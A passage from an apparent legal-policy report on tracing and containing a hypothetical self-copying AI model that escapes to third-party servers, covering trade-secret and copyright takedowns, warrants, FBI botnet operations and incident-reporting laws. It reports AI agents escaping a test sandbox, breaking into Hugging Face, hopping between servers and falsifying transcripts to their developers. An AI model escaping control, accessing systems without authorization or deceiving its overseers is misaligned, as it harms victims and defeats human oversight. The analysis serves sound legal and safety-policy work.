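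This procedure would suit a case where a former employee has the weights on a laptop at home, but it doesn't suit any of the three machines in the hypothetical. If the model copied itself, no person took the weights by improper means. The university has the weights on its server but didn't steal them or conspire with anyone who did. Even if a thief had rented the Virginia account, the provider's servers would probably be out of reach. The Senate committee that reported the bill explained that the possession requirement protects a server's operator when somebody else has stored a stolen secret on it.

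Seizures were also rare in the act's first year. Five Minute Law's *Ex Parte Seizure Orders Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) counted only one or two and attributed this mainly to judges finding that an ordinary restraining order was enough.

An ordinary injunction is more likely to succeed, even if no person stole the files. Under the act, a person can also misappropriate a secret by using or disclosing it after learning that they acquired it by accident or mistake. The company could therefore write to each host, explain what the files are and ask it not to run, share or publish them. A host that began using the model for its own work after receiving the letter could be liable, and a court could forbid a threatened use.

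But a host that merely keeps the disk isn't clearly using or disclosing anything. The university may want to keep the disk as evidence against the company. A court could order the university to keep the weights confidential during the dispute, which would protect the secret without returning or deleting the files. If a copy of the model had already published the weights, there might be no secret left to protect.

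### Can a copyright notice remove the weights?

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act offers a quicker procedure that doesn't require a judge. A copyright owner sends a host a notice that identifies the work and the location of the copied file. A host that promptly removes the file is protected from liability for its customer's infringement. If the customer objects, the host generally restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. A host can remove the file without knowing who put it there, so this procedure depends less on a human culprit than a lawsuit does.

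The act also lets a copyright owner get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an alleged infringer without first filing a lawsuit. That could save the company several days, though in Virginia the subpoena may reveal only the innocent cardholder's name.

Copyright may not protect model weights. US copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Engineers choose the training data and design the training process, but software calculates the billions of numbers that make up the weights. If the model also copied code that the company's staff wrote, the company would have a firmer copyright claim to that code.

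Hosts may comply with a copyright notice even when the sender's claim to the copyright is untested. In March 2023, after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent copyright notices to GitHub, which removed a repository that helped people download the weights, although no court had ruled that Meta owned a copyright in them. A sender who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can be liable for damages, so a company should say exactly which files it claims and why.

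Microsoft already uses copyright to speed up takedowns. It looks for malware that uses its programming interfaces and tells the hosts that the malware violates its copyright. Microsoft cites *Google v. Oracle* (2021) as holding that such interfaces are copyrightable, but the Supreme Court only assumed this for the sake of argument and ruled that Google's copying was fair use. An AI company that used this method would need a better legal basis, particularly if the host's customer was likely to object.

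### The cloud account and the repository

For the Virginia account, the company should immediately call the provider's security team and send an abuse report, asking the provider to isolate and copy the machine before suspending the account. Meanwhile, the company can prepare a lawsuit in case the provider doesn't respond. The federal court for eastern Virginia issued the Trickbot and Storm-2139 orders, and the server's location would help establish jurisdiction there. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft argued that foreign defendants had directed their conduct at Virginia partly by using an Amazon server there and web domains managed by companies in the state.

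The public repository is harder to deal with. The commands in it aren't the company's work, so a copyright notice would probably fail. The platform can remove them under its rules against malware. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* reports that Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139 led to the removal of a GitHub repository. But removing the repository might leave the copies running on their last instructions, or make them switch to another channel the company hasn't found.

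The platform's logs are probably more useful to the company than quickly removing the page. Every copy that fetches commands has to contact the platform, so the logs could reveal copies beyond the three the company knows about. Microsoft gets this information from sinkholes, but a court is unlikely to let an AI company take over an ordinary code-hosting platform. The court could instead order the platform to preserve its logs and disclose the addresses of the machines that fetched the commands. But the copies keep receiving commands until the platform removes the page. Leaving it up for a few hours might be reasonable if the known hosts have already isolated their machines, but it would be much harder to justify if a copy is inside a hospital.

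One advantage of going through a court is that a judge examines the evidence before a stranger's server goes offline. A provider that follows the order can cite it if its customer complains, and the order can compel a provider that has ignored the company's emails. The company also avoids the criminal risk of logging in to the server itself.

Court orders are slow, and one that lists particular servers or domains soon goes out of date if the model keeps moving. Palisade's agent took about 50 minutes per hop. At that pace, a model could move 28 times in the 24 hours after a company filed suit. In the Amadey case, Microsoft asked the court on June 23 to modify the restraining order and received the new version two days later.

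A US order also doesn't bind a hosting company in Germany with no business in the United States. When Microsoft acted against RedVDS, a service that rented virtual machines to criminals, it obtained court orders in both Florida and Britain. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* explains that Microsoft went to the British court because a UK provider hosted the infrastructure. If the German host refused to help, the California company would similarly need an order from a German court, and would have to show that court whom it was suing and why.

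## Can police get a warrant when no person may be guilty?

The FBI can get a warrant to search the university's server in Ohio without naming a suspect. It has to show that the server probably holds evidence of a crime. That is easy if somebody stole the California company's model or is writing its commands. If the model escaped without anyone intending it, there may be no crime, because US computer crime law covers people who mean to get into a computer. The FBI could probably get its first warrants anyway, since nobody can rule out a human culprit in the first hours. Its legal position would weaken if the evidence then pointed to the model alone.

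### What a warrant requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching or seizing property. An officer must swear to the facts and show probable cause, and the warrant must describe the place to search and the things to seize. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains probable cause as a "fair probability" that the material is connected with a crime and is in that place. This standard is higher than reasonable suspicion but lower than "more likely than not."

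Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs federal warrants, lets officers search for evidence of a crime, illegal goods, the proceeds of crime, and property used or intended for use in a crime. None of these requires a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), police had searched a student newspaper for photographs of demonstrators who had attacked officers. They didn't suspect anyone at the newspaper, and the Supreme Court held that they didn't need to. The university's innocence therefore wouldn't prevent police from getting a warrant.

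There must still be a crime. An officer can't get a search warrant under Rule 41 merely because a machine is dangerous or because the public needs to know what happened on it.

### Is an autonomous break-in a crime?

Prosecutors must prove the defendant's state of mind, called mens rea. The CFAA's provisions on unauthorized access and on damaging commands, § 1030(a)(2) and § 1030(a)(5)(A), both require intent. Two others don't require intent to cause damage, but they still require someone to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies if that person recklessly causes damage, and § 1030(a)(5)(C) applies if the access causes damage and loss, even without recklessness.

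The case for prosecuting a company whose AI broke out relies on recklessness. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company might violate § 1030(a)(5)(B) if it disabled a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the internet. The paper cites two cases in which defendants hadn't meant to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose worm had spread across university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a civil claim proceed over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged a car's system.

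But Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update. They were wrong about the consequences, whereas a company whose model escapes didn't mean it to enter anyone else's computer. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* lists intentional access as a separate element that the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt, so proving recklessness about the damage isn't enough.

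Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. The Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. The usual definition of recklessness is less strict and requires only that a person knowingly ignore a serious and unjustified risk. Calo added that it should now be easier to prove that a company could have anticipated a break-in, because such incidents have begun to happen.

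Prosecutors might also argue that the company was willfully blind, meaning it deliberately avoided learning what its agents were doing. Courts accept willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, but whether it can replace intent is less clear. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests the doctrine could matter most when a user gives a capable agent vague instructions. The law firm thinks intent would be much harder to prove if the agent did something nobody anticipated, unless the company had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or given the agent excessive permissions.

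It can be hard to say what counts as a warning. In June, OpenAI's staff saw an agent scanning the company's internal network and let the test continue. A prosecutor might call that a warning, but a scan of OpenAI's own network doesn't clearly show that agents will break into another company.

Another possibility is the model's own intent. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* points out that the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems, and cites two scholars who argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions. But the CFAA punishes "whoever" commits the offense, and courts have not treated software as a person who can commit a federal crime. As the law stands, a company that genuinely tried to contain its model has probably not violated the CFAA, and neither has the model.

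President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 doesn't change this. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It is aimed at people who use AI to commit crimes. A president can't widen a criminal statute by executive order, so the order might make the FBI quicker to open a case but wouldn't help it show probable cause.

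### What happens as the evidence changes

The FBI doesn't have to resolve these questions before it applies for a warrant. In the first hours of the hypothetical, somebody quite likely stole the weights or is writing the commands in the public repository. When Hugging Face reported its break-in, nobody outside OpenAI had reason to think the attacker was a company's runaway test. At that point, an officer could have sworn truthfully that an unknown hacker was probably responsible.

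The stolen card is also evidence of a crime. Even if the model entered the card number, a person probably stole it first, and the records of the Virginia account may help identify the thief. But that would do little to justify a search in Ohio.

If the company's logs then show that the model left by itself, the officer would have to tell the judge about them. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant that an officer obtained through deliberate or reckless falsehoods, and lower courts apply the same rule to important omissions.

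The most obvious remaining suspect would be the company. If prosecutors thought its recklessness might be a crime, the FBI could seek a warrant for the university's server as evidence of the damage. But the company's lawyers would then probably tell its engineers to stop talking to the FBI, and the FBI would lose the help of the people who know the model best.

### Which judge can authorize a remote search?

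A federal magistrate judge can normally issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district. The FBI knows where the Ohio server is, so it can apply to a judge in that district. For the Virginia account, the FBI would more likely use a warrant under § 2703 of the Stored Communications Act to make the provider hand over the files.

Since December 1, 2016, Rule 41(b)(6) has let a judge in a district where activities related to a crime may have occurred authorize remote searches outside that district. It applies when computers are hidden or spread across the country, two situations that Coppage's *The New Rule 41* describes as narrow. The rule lets more judges issue the warrant, but the FBI still needs probable cause.

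An officer who doesn't know where a computer is can't tell which district's judge to ask for a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) explains that this problem had become more pressing as more people made their communications anonymous. Under Rule 41(b)(6)(A), a judge can authorize a remote search if technology has concealed the computer's location. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the rule's drafters to reject the amendment, partly because this provision would let police remotely install surveillance software on a target's computer.

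The company knows where the three copies in the hypothetical are, so this provision doesn't apply to them. It could apply to a fourth copy that connects through an anonymity network. The text doesn't require that a person hid the location, so the provision should still apply if the model hid it. But if a copy makes no effort to hide, the FBI's failure to find it may not be enough. A judge might reasonably ask why the FBI hadn't first got the copy's address from the code repository's operator.

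Rule 41(b)(6)(B) is for botnets. In an investigation of a violation of § 1030(a)(5), it allows a single warrant to cover damaged computers in five or more districts. The Justice Department had argued that coordinating 94 warrants at once was impossible in practice. Almost every part of this provision is hard to apply to the hypothetical.

The computers must be protected computers that have been damaged without authorization. The FBI's December 2023 *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* argued that malware had damaged hacked routers by impairing their integrity, although the routers still worked. By that reasoning, the copy of the model damaged the Ohio server when it installed itself. It is less clear whether the Virginia machine was damaged, because the provider rented it out to run a customer's software. The customer may have cheated the provider without damaging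 the machine.

If only the Ohio server counts, the model would have to break into computers in four more districts before the FBI could use the provision. At 50 minutes per hop, that would take about three hours and 20 minutes if every hop reached a new district. Until then, the FBI could apply to a separate judge for each machine.

The hardest part is showing a violation of § 1030(a)(5). In the router case, the FBI alleged that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had installed the malware, so somebody had intentionally caused the damage. The FBI could make the same argument about an unknown person posting commands for the copies. If another copy was writing the commands, no person would have knowingly transmitted a command or intentionally accessed a computer.

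Because the rule covers "an investigation of a violation", the FBI could argue that it doesn't have to prove who wrote the commands before searching. That argument is reasonable while a person and the model both remain likely sources. But if the FBI already knew that no human was involved, the five-district provision probably wouldn't help it, no matter how many computers the model had reached.

### How the FBI has entered innocent people's machines

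The FBI has already sent commands to computers whose owners it didn't suspect of anything. In April 2021, it targeted web shells, pieces of code that hackers had left on Microsoft Exchange email servers to control them remotely. According to the Justice Department (2021), the FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete the shell, which the command identified by its exact file path.

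The December 2023 warrant concerned Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that was hiding its activity behind malware-infected routers in American homes and small offices. The FBI sent out one of the malware's own commands, which only infected routers would answer, and then deleted the malware from those routers. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, owners could undo the FBI's other changes by restarting their routers, though this could leave the routers open to reinfection.

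In 2024, the FBI took over the servers that another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, used to control its botnet. The operators tried to overwhelm the FBI's systems with traffic but failed to stop the operation, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (November 2026) announced that officers had removed Gootloader from servers, including hacked WordPress sites. Criminals had used the malware to infect at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and sold ransomware gangs access to them.

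| Operation | Computers | What officers did | How owners were to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells (2021) | Hundreds of US servers | Copied and removed the web shells, but didn't patch the servers or look for other malware | By email from the FBI or through their internet providers |
| Volt Typhoon (2023, announced in 2024) | Hundreds of US routers | Identified infected routers, deleted the malware and blocked reconnection | From the FBI or their internet providers, and through public notices; the FBI asked to delay notice for up to 60 days |
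| Flax Typhoon (2024) | A botnet of more than 200,000 devices worldwide | Took over the control servers and sent commands disabling the malware | US owners, through their internet providers |
| Gootloader (2026) | More than 100 servers | Removed the malware and seized US domain names | With help from internet providers, computer emergency teams and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation |

These methods might not work on an escaped model. In the Volt Typhoon operation, the FBI tested its commands on every type of router it planned to target, and the malware came with a delete function. A model might not have one. The FBI could look for files that match the company's weights, but it would have to search a machine to find out whether the model is there, and a modified copy wouldn't match.

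The Kelihos botnet is a closer comparison for copies that communicate directly with each other. Its infected computers shared control instead of relying on one central server. The government used warrants under the five-district provision to feed these computers false routing information until they communicated only with a server run by the FBI. A capable model might notice such a change and find another channel, unlike malware that follows its programming.

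### Searching, copying and deleting

The FBI should ask the judge for permission to search the Ohio server, copy evidence from it and delete the model, because permission for one doesn't automatically cover the others. Finding the model is a search, and deleting it is a seizure because the Supreme Court defined a seizure in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property. Courts have disagreed on whether copying data is also a seizure if the owner keeps the original, but Rule 41(b)(6) allows warrants to "seize or copy" electronic information.

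The Volt Typhoon warrant shows how narrow this permission can be. It let the FBI delete the malware and interfere with its communications, but not copy other content from the routers. Officers collected only technical information, such as the addresses each router communicated with. In April 2026, the Justice Department reported another operation, in which the FBI sent commands to routers hacked by Russian military intelligence to collect evidence and reset their settings. The Department said the FBI had not collected the legitimate users' content.

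Officers investigating an AI would want a full copy of the Ohio server's disk and memory as evidence, which a warrant covering only deletion would not let them collect. A judge could allow the full copy but limit what they examined afterwards.

Deletion also depends more directly on a crime. In the router case, the FBI justified deletion by arguing that the hacked routers were instrumentalities, or tools, of computer crimes. If nobody committed a crime, the university's server wasn't a tool for one.

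Prosecutors can also use civil forfeiture, in which the government sues property instead of a person, but they must still connect the property to a crime. Another civil law, 18 U.S.C. § 1345, lets prosecutors seek injunctions against certain frauds. They used it in 2014, along with a law against illegal interception, to get an order redirecting traffic from the Gameover Zeus botnet. Section 1345 might help with the stolen card in Virginia, but it doesn't cover break-ins generally. The Congressional Research Service notes that a past bill would have extended it to violations of § 1030(a)(5) that damaged at least 100 computers in a year.

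### Consent and emergencies

The simplest way for the FBI to search the Ohio server is to ask the university. A search with voluntary consent needs neither a warrant nor probable cause, so it doesn't matter whether the escape was a crime. The university can also let the FBI copy the disk and delete the model. Under *United States v. Matlock* (1974), a third party can consent to a search of property over which it has common authority, but that might not include a professor's private, password-protected files.

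In Virginia, whoever rented the account would have a weak claim to privacy. In *United States v. Caymen* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that a man who fraudulently obtained a laptop with someone else's credit card had no legitimate expectation of privacy in its contents. If the model rented the account, it is even less likely that anyone could object on constitutional grounds. The Stored Communications Act would still restrict what the provider could give the FBI without legal process.

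If the university can't be reached or refuses, the FBI can act without a warrant only in an emergency. Police may enter to stop someone from destroying evidence, but a model that copies itself to another server doesn't necessarily destroy anything on the first one. The FBI would have a better argument if the copy was wiping its logs. Officers can also get warrants quickly, which can weaken the case for acting without one. In the Volt Typhoon case, the officer swore the oath to the judge by telephone, though writing the application would have taken longer.

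A threat to life would give the FBI much stronger grounds, even without a crime. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court held that police may enter a home without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. If the copy in Ohio were about to disable hospital equipment, the FBI could plausibly use the same reasoning to enter the server and stop the copy. No court appears to have applied the rule to an escaped AI. Once the danger had passed, officers would normally need a warrant or the university's consent to search for evidence.

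In a less serious emergency, the FBI could try to preserve the server's current state while waiting for a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court allowed police to keep a man out of his home for about two hours so he couldn't destroy drugs while they got a warrant. Disconnecting the server from the internet for a similar period would be much less intrusive than searching it, but could still disrupt the university's work.

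The law on fires comes closest to what an AI investigation needs. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant and stay for a reasonable time to investigate the cause. If officials return later, they can get an administrative warrant to keep looking for the cause, and they need a criminal warrant only once they are looking for evidence of arson. The Fourth Amendment therefore doesn't always require suspicion of a crime. But fire officials have legal authority to investigate fires that may be accidental, whereas the FBI can't get a comparable warrant under Rule 41 for an accidental AI escape.

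### When a company becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't normally apply to a private company's search. It does apply if the company is acting as the government's agent, meaning on its behalf. James Silver, writing in a Department of Justice journal, tells prosecutors not to ask or direct companies to carry out searches, or even appear to do so. A court might treat such a search as an illegal government search and exclude the evidence from a trial.

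Whether a private person's search counts as the government's depends heavily on whether the police were involved before it. In *United States v. Hardin* (2008), police asked an apartment manager to check whether a fugitive was in one of the apartments. The manager had his own reason to want the man gone only after the police told him about the fugitive. The Sixth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Ohio, held that he had acted as the government's agent. In *United States v. Highbull* (2018), another appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply to a private citizen who had taken a USB drive before contacting the police.

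The California company has its own reason to look for its model, and it should record that reason before it calls the FBI. If the university has already let the company's engineers onto the server, they can report what they find. If an FBI officer then asks them to look through a professor's email to find out who stole the weights, they start to resemble the apartment manager. The FBI would do better to get a warrant and bring the engineers along to help carry it out, which federal law allows. If the company is a suspect, an independent expert would be safer.

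Only people whose own rights the police violated can have evidence excluded, and only if there is a prosecution. A private helper's status therefore matters most when a human thief may go on trial. If the model acted alone, a judge may never have to consider the helper's status, but the university could still object to an illegal search.

Investigators may also be limited in what they can tell the company. Grand jury secrecy can prevent prosecutors from sharing what they obtain through a grand jury subpoena, even with private investigators who are helping them. Silver recommends that prosecutors instead use a court order under § 2703(d) of the Stored Communications Act when they expect to share details such as network addresses. The FBI may have to plan for such sharing from the start if it wants the company to recognize other copies of the model.

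### Intelligence agencies and the military

Intelligence and military powers are poorly suited to an AI that isn't working for a foreign government or group. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally allows surveillance inside the United States only if the target is a foreign power or its agent. A model built in California and running in Ohio is neither, unless somebody abroad has taken control of it. Intelligence agencies have more freedom outside the country, but a copy of the model doesn't become a foreign agent just by being in Germany.

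Federal law authorizes the military to conduct cyber operations to defend the country, including against attacks by a foreign power. But the Posse Comitatus Act and related rules generally prevent the military from enforcing criminal law at home, so civilian agencies would be mainly responsible for responding to an AI escape with no foreign connection.

The military and intelligence agencies can still help. *FBI Shuts Down Chinese Botnet* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a report that the FBI coordinated the Flax Typhoon operation with the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber National Mission Force. A Beijing company ran the botnet for Chinese state-sponsored hackers, so the case had a clear foreign principal, but the government still obtained a court order before sending commands to the infected devices.

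## Which public bodies could take the case, and do they have the capacity?

If the Ohio university refuses to let anyone onto its server, the FBI is the agency most likely to get in, because it can ask a judge for a warrant. The public bodies that know most about AI have no such power. The European Commission can demand documents from the California company and test its model, and state attorneys general can subpoena the company's records, but neither can enter a computer the model has broken into. The FBI has used warrants on many thousands of hacked machines, but it would still struggle to follow a model that moves every 50 minutes.

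### What US agencies can compel

The FBI can investigate computer crime anywhere in the country, and the prosecutors it works with can get warrants, subpoenas and court orders for records. They can use these on anyone who holds evidence, including the university, the cloud provider and the platform that hosts the code repository. The main legal limit is that a crime must probably have occurred, which is uncertain if the model escaped by itself.

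The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps organizations defend their networks and recover from attacks. It can order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems, but it can work on a university's systems only if the university invites it. Congress has also given it a narrow subpoena power. If CISA finds a vulnerable device that appears to belong to critical infrastructure and can't tell whose it is, it can make the internet provider name the customer. That could help CISA warn a water utility before a copy of the model attacked it, but the subpoena wouldn't let CISA examine the utility's computers.

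The government's AI specialists work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models under agreements with the companies. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's review of the summer's events, explains that Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary process for government access before a model's release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The August 1 deadline for designing that process passed without a publicly confirmed framework. CAISI could help the FBI understand an escaped model, but it can't force the developer to hand over the original.

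The Commerce Department has a much stronger tool in export controls. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic it needed a license to share two of its models with any foreign national, including employees. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, and shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls almost 20 days later, after Anthropic had promised, among other things, to report malicious activity and give the government access to models before release.

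The federal government can evidently act within hours when it is dealing with a known company. But the June order worked because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed. A copy running in Ohio outside its developer's control would keep running even if the developer lacked a required license.

State attorneys general can investigate the developer under consumer protection law. In early August, Alabama joined the group of 15 states that told OpenAI to preserve its records (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). Alabama then issued a subpoena on August 24. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state wants all potentially relevant documents and data to find out whether OpenAI violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

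That subpoena could produce internal warnings and test plans that OpenAI has never published, but it came six weeks after the agents had left Hugging Face, too late to help trace them. An attorney general may also be able to demand records from a university or a hosting company. However, a subpoena only requires the recipient to hand over material and doesn't let state investigators log in to the recipient's systems. The Stored Communications Act also limits what a cloud provider may give them.

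### What the EU and Britain can compel

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for the most capable ones. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from a model's provider, evaluate the model, and order the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

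All these powers apply to the provider. The AI Office could make the California company produce the logs that show the weights leaving, or let evaluators study how the original model behaves when it has access to a network. Both would help trace the copy. But the office couldn't search the German host's machine, so somebody would have to go to the German police for that. An order to withdraw the model from the market would also have no effect on a copy that nobody is selling.

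In Britain, the National Crime Agency (NCA) investigates serious and organized crime, including major computer attacks. It has one legal advantage over the FBI. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, its director general can issue a warrant to enter a computer to prevent death or injury, as well as to prevent or detect serious crime. A judicial commissioner must approve the warrant beforehand, or afterwards in urgent cases. Preventing death or injury doesn't require a crime, so the NCA could use this ground against an escaped model that threatened a hospital.

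The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no legal power to demand anything. It tests models that companies choose to give it. Its staff would be valuable to the NCA as experts, except perhaps in a case like the Mythos 5 incident, which happened during the institute's own test. In such a case, an investigator would have to treat the institute as a witness.

### The Commission's inquiry and the research exemption

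The Commission has gone further in responding to the 2026 break-ins than any other AI regulator. It was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on July 31, two days before its powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

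Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, though the decision might slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

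The AI Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" at that stage. Both companies were running tests when their agents got out. Some lawyers therefore think the incidents are outside the Commission's authority, but Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the inquiry believe the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

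The European Commission has some decent arguments that the AI Act applies before a model is released. Under Recital 115, providers should report a serious incident caused by the "development or use" of a model, and the word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. However, a recital can't override an article. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but the Act's rules on such testing concern planned trials, and OpenAI didn't plan for this to happen.

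The companies' position is weaker for models they had already released. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes an OpenAI statement describing the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". If Sol was on the European market by early July, the exemption for unreleased models would cover only the pre-release model. A court might still count testing a released model as research, but that would be a generous reading.

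The dispute matters for any future trace because companies often switch off a model's safeguards to test it, as OpenAI did in July. If the exemption covers such tests, the AI Office may be unable to demand records about the period when an escape is most likely. In the hypothetical, the California company would first ask its lawyers whether the escaped model had ever been on sale in Europe.

### Who has to report an escape?

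An agency can't investigate an escape it hasn't heard about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also imposes a reporting duty. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, contains more detailed reporting commitments.

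| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Does an escape without injury count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Death or injury from a loss of control or from the theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Only if the model also deceived its developer |
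| **New York, RAISE Act** | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably only on similar terms |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not clearly |
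| **EU code of practice** | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Five days for a breach, two for disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | Yes |

According to KQED, the California law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason is sound, since the California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists death or bodily injury as a condition for reporting both stolen weights and loss of control. The second is more doubtful, because the exclusion applies to deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. So a state lawyer could argue that the falsified transcripts METR and Redwood found were reportable deception.

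That lawyer would also have to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would dispute this. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million.

New York's law gives companies less time to report an incident than California's does. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York also requires a report when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whereas California requires one only when an incident has definitely taken place. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the report must also state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model. But the final text borrows much of its language from California's law. The version that New York's legislature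 passed in June 2025 would have covered the escape of model weights even if no one was injured, provided the escape showed an increased risk of serious harm.

The European code deals with an escape most directly. It requires a company to report cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as breaches within five days, even if the company only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The initial report must describe the chain of events, the victims and the company's response. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and keep its documentation for at least five years. Much of this would be useful to an investigator who arrived late.

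A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that an escape isn't a "serious incident". The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out, lists kinds of harm and doesn't mention break-ins. The research exemption might also remove the duty.

Even under the code, the five-day reporting period starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, so its report would have been due on July 25, twelve days after the agents left Hugging Face. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August, and its deadline would have run from then. The code commits companies to checking police reports, news coverage and incident databases for signs of their models, but a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed won't appear in them.

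All these deadlines are long for a model that is still moving. At 50 minutes per hop, it could move 86 times in New York's 72 hours, 144 times in the code's five days and 432 times in California's 15 days. A company may still call the FBI on the first day. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the July attack, according to KQED.

Victims may also have to report incidents. A 2022 federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, directs CISA to write rules requiring organizations in important sectors to report major incidents to it within 72 hours. CISA's 2024 draft would have covered universities that receive federal student aid, so the Ohio university might have to report the break-in even if the California company didn't. A bill in Congress could also change the developers' duties. Spencer Fane describes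 a June discussion draft that would require transparency reports from the largest developers and suspend state laws on frontier AI safety for three years.

### Staff, caseload and speed

The agencies that would receive these reports are busy, and some have shrunk. CISA went from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025, and the White House proposed cutting nearly $500 million from its budget of roughly $3 billion. The FBI received 859,532 internet crime complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Most were about fraud rather than break-ins, but the same investigators handle both. FBI figures that Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025 showed that nearly a quarter of its agents were working on immigration enforcement. The figures didn't show how many of those agents had come from cyber squads.

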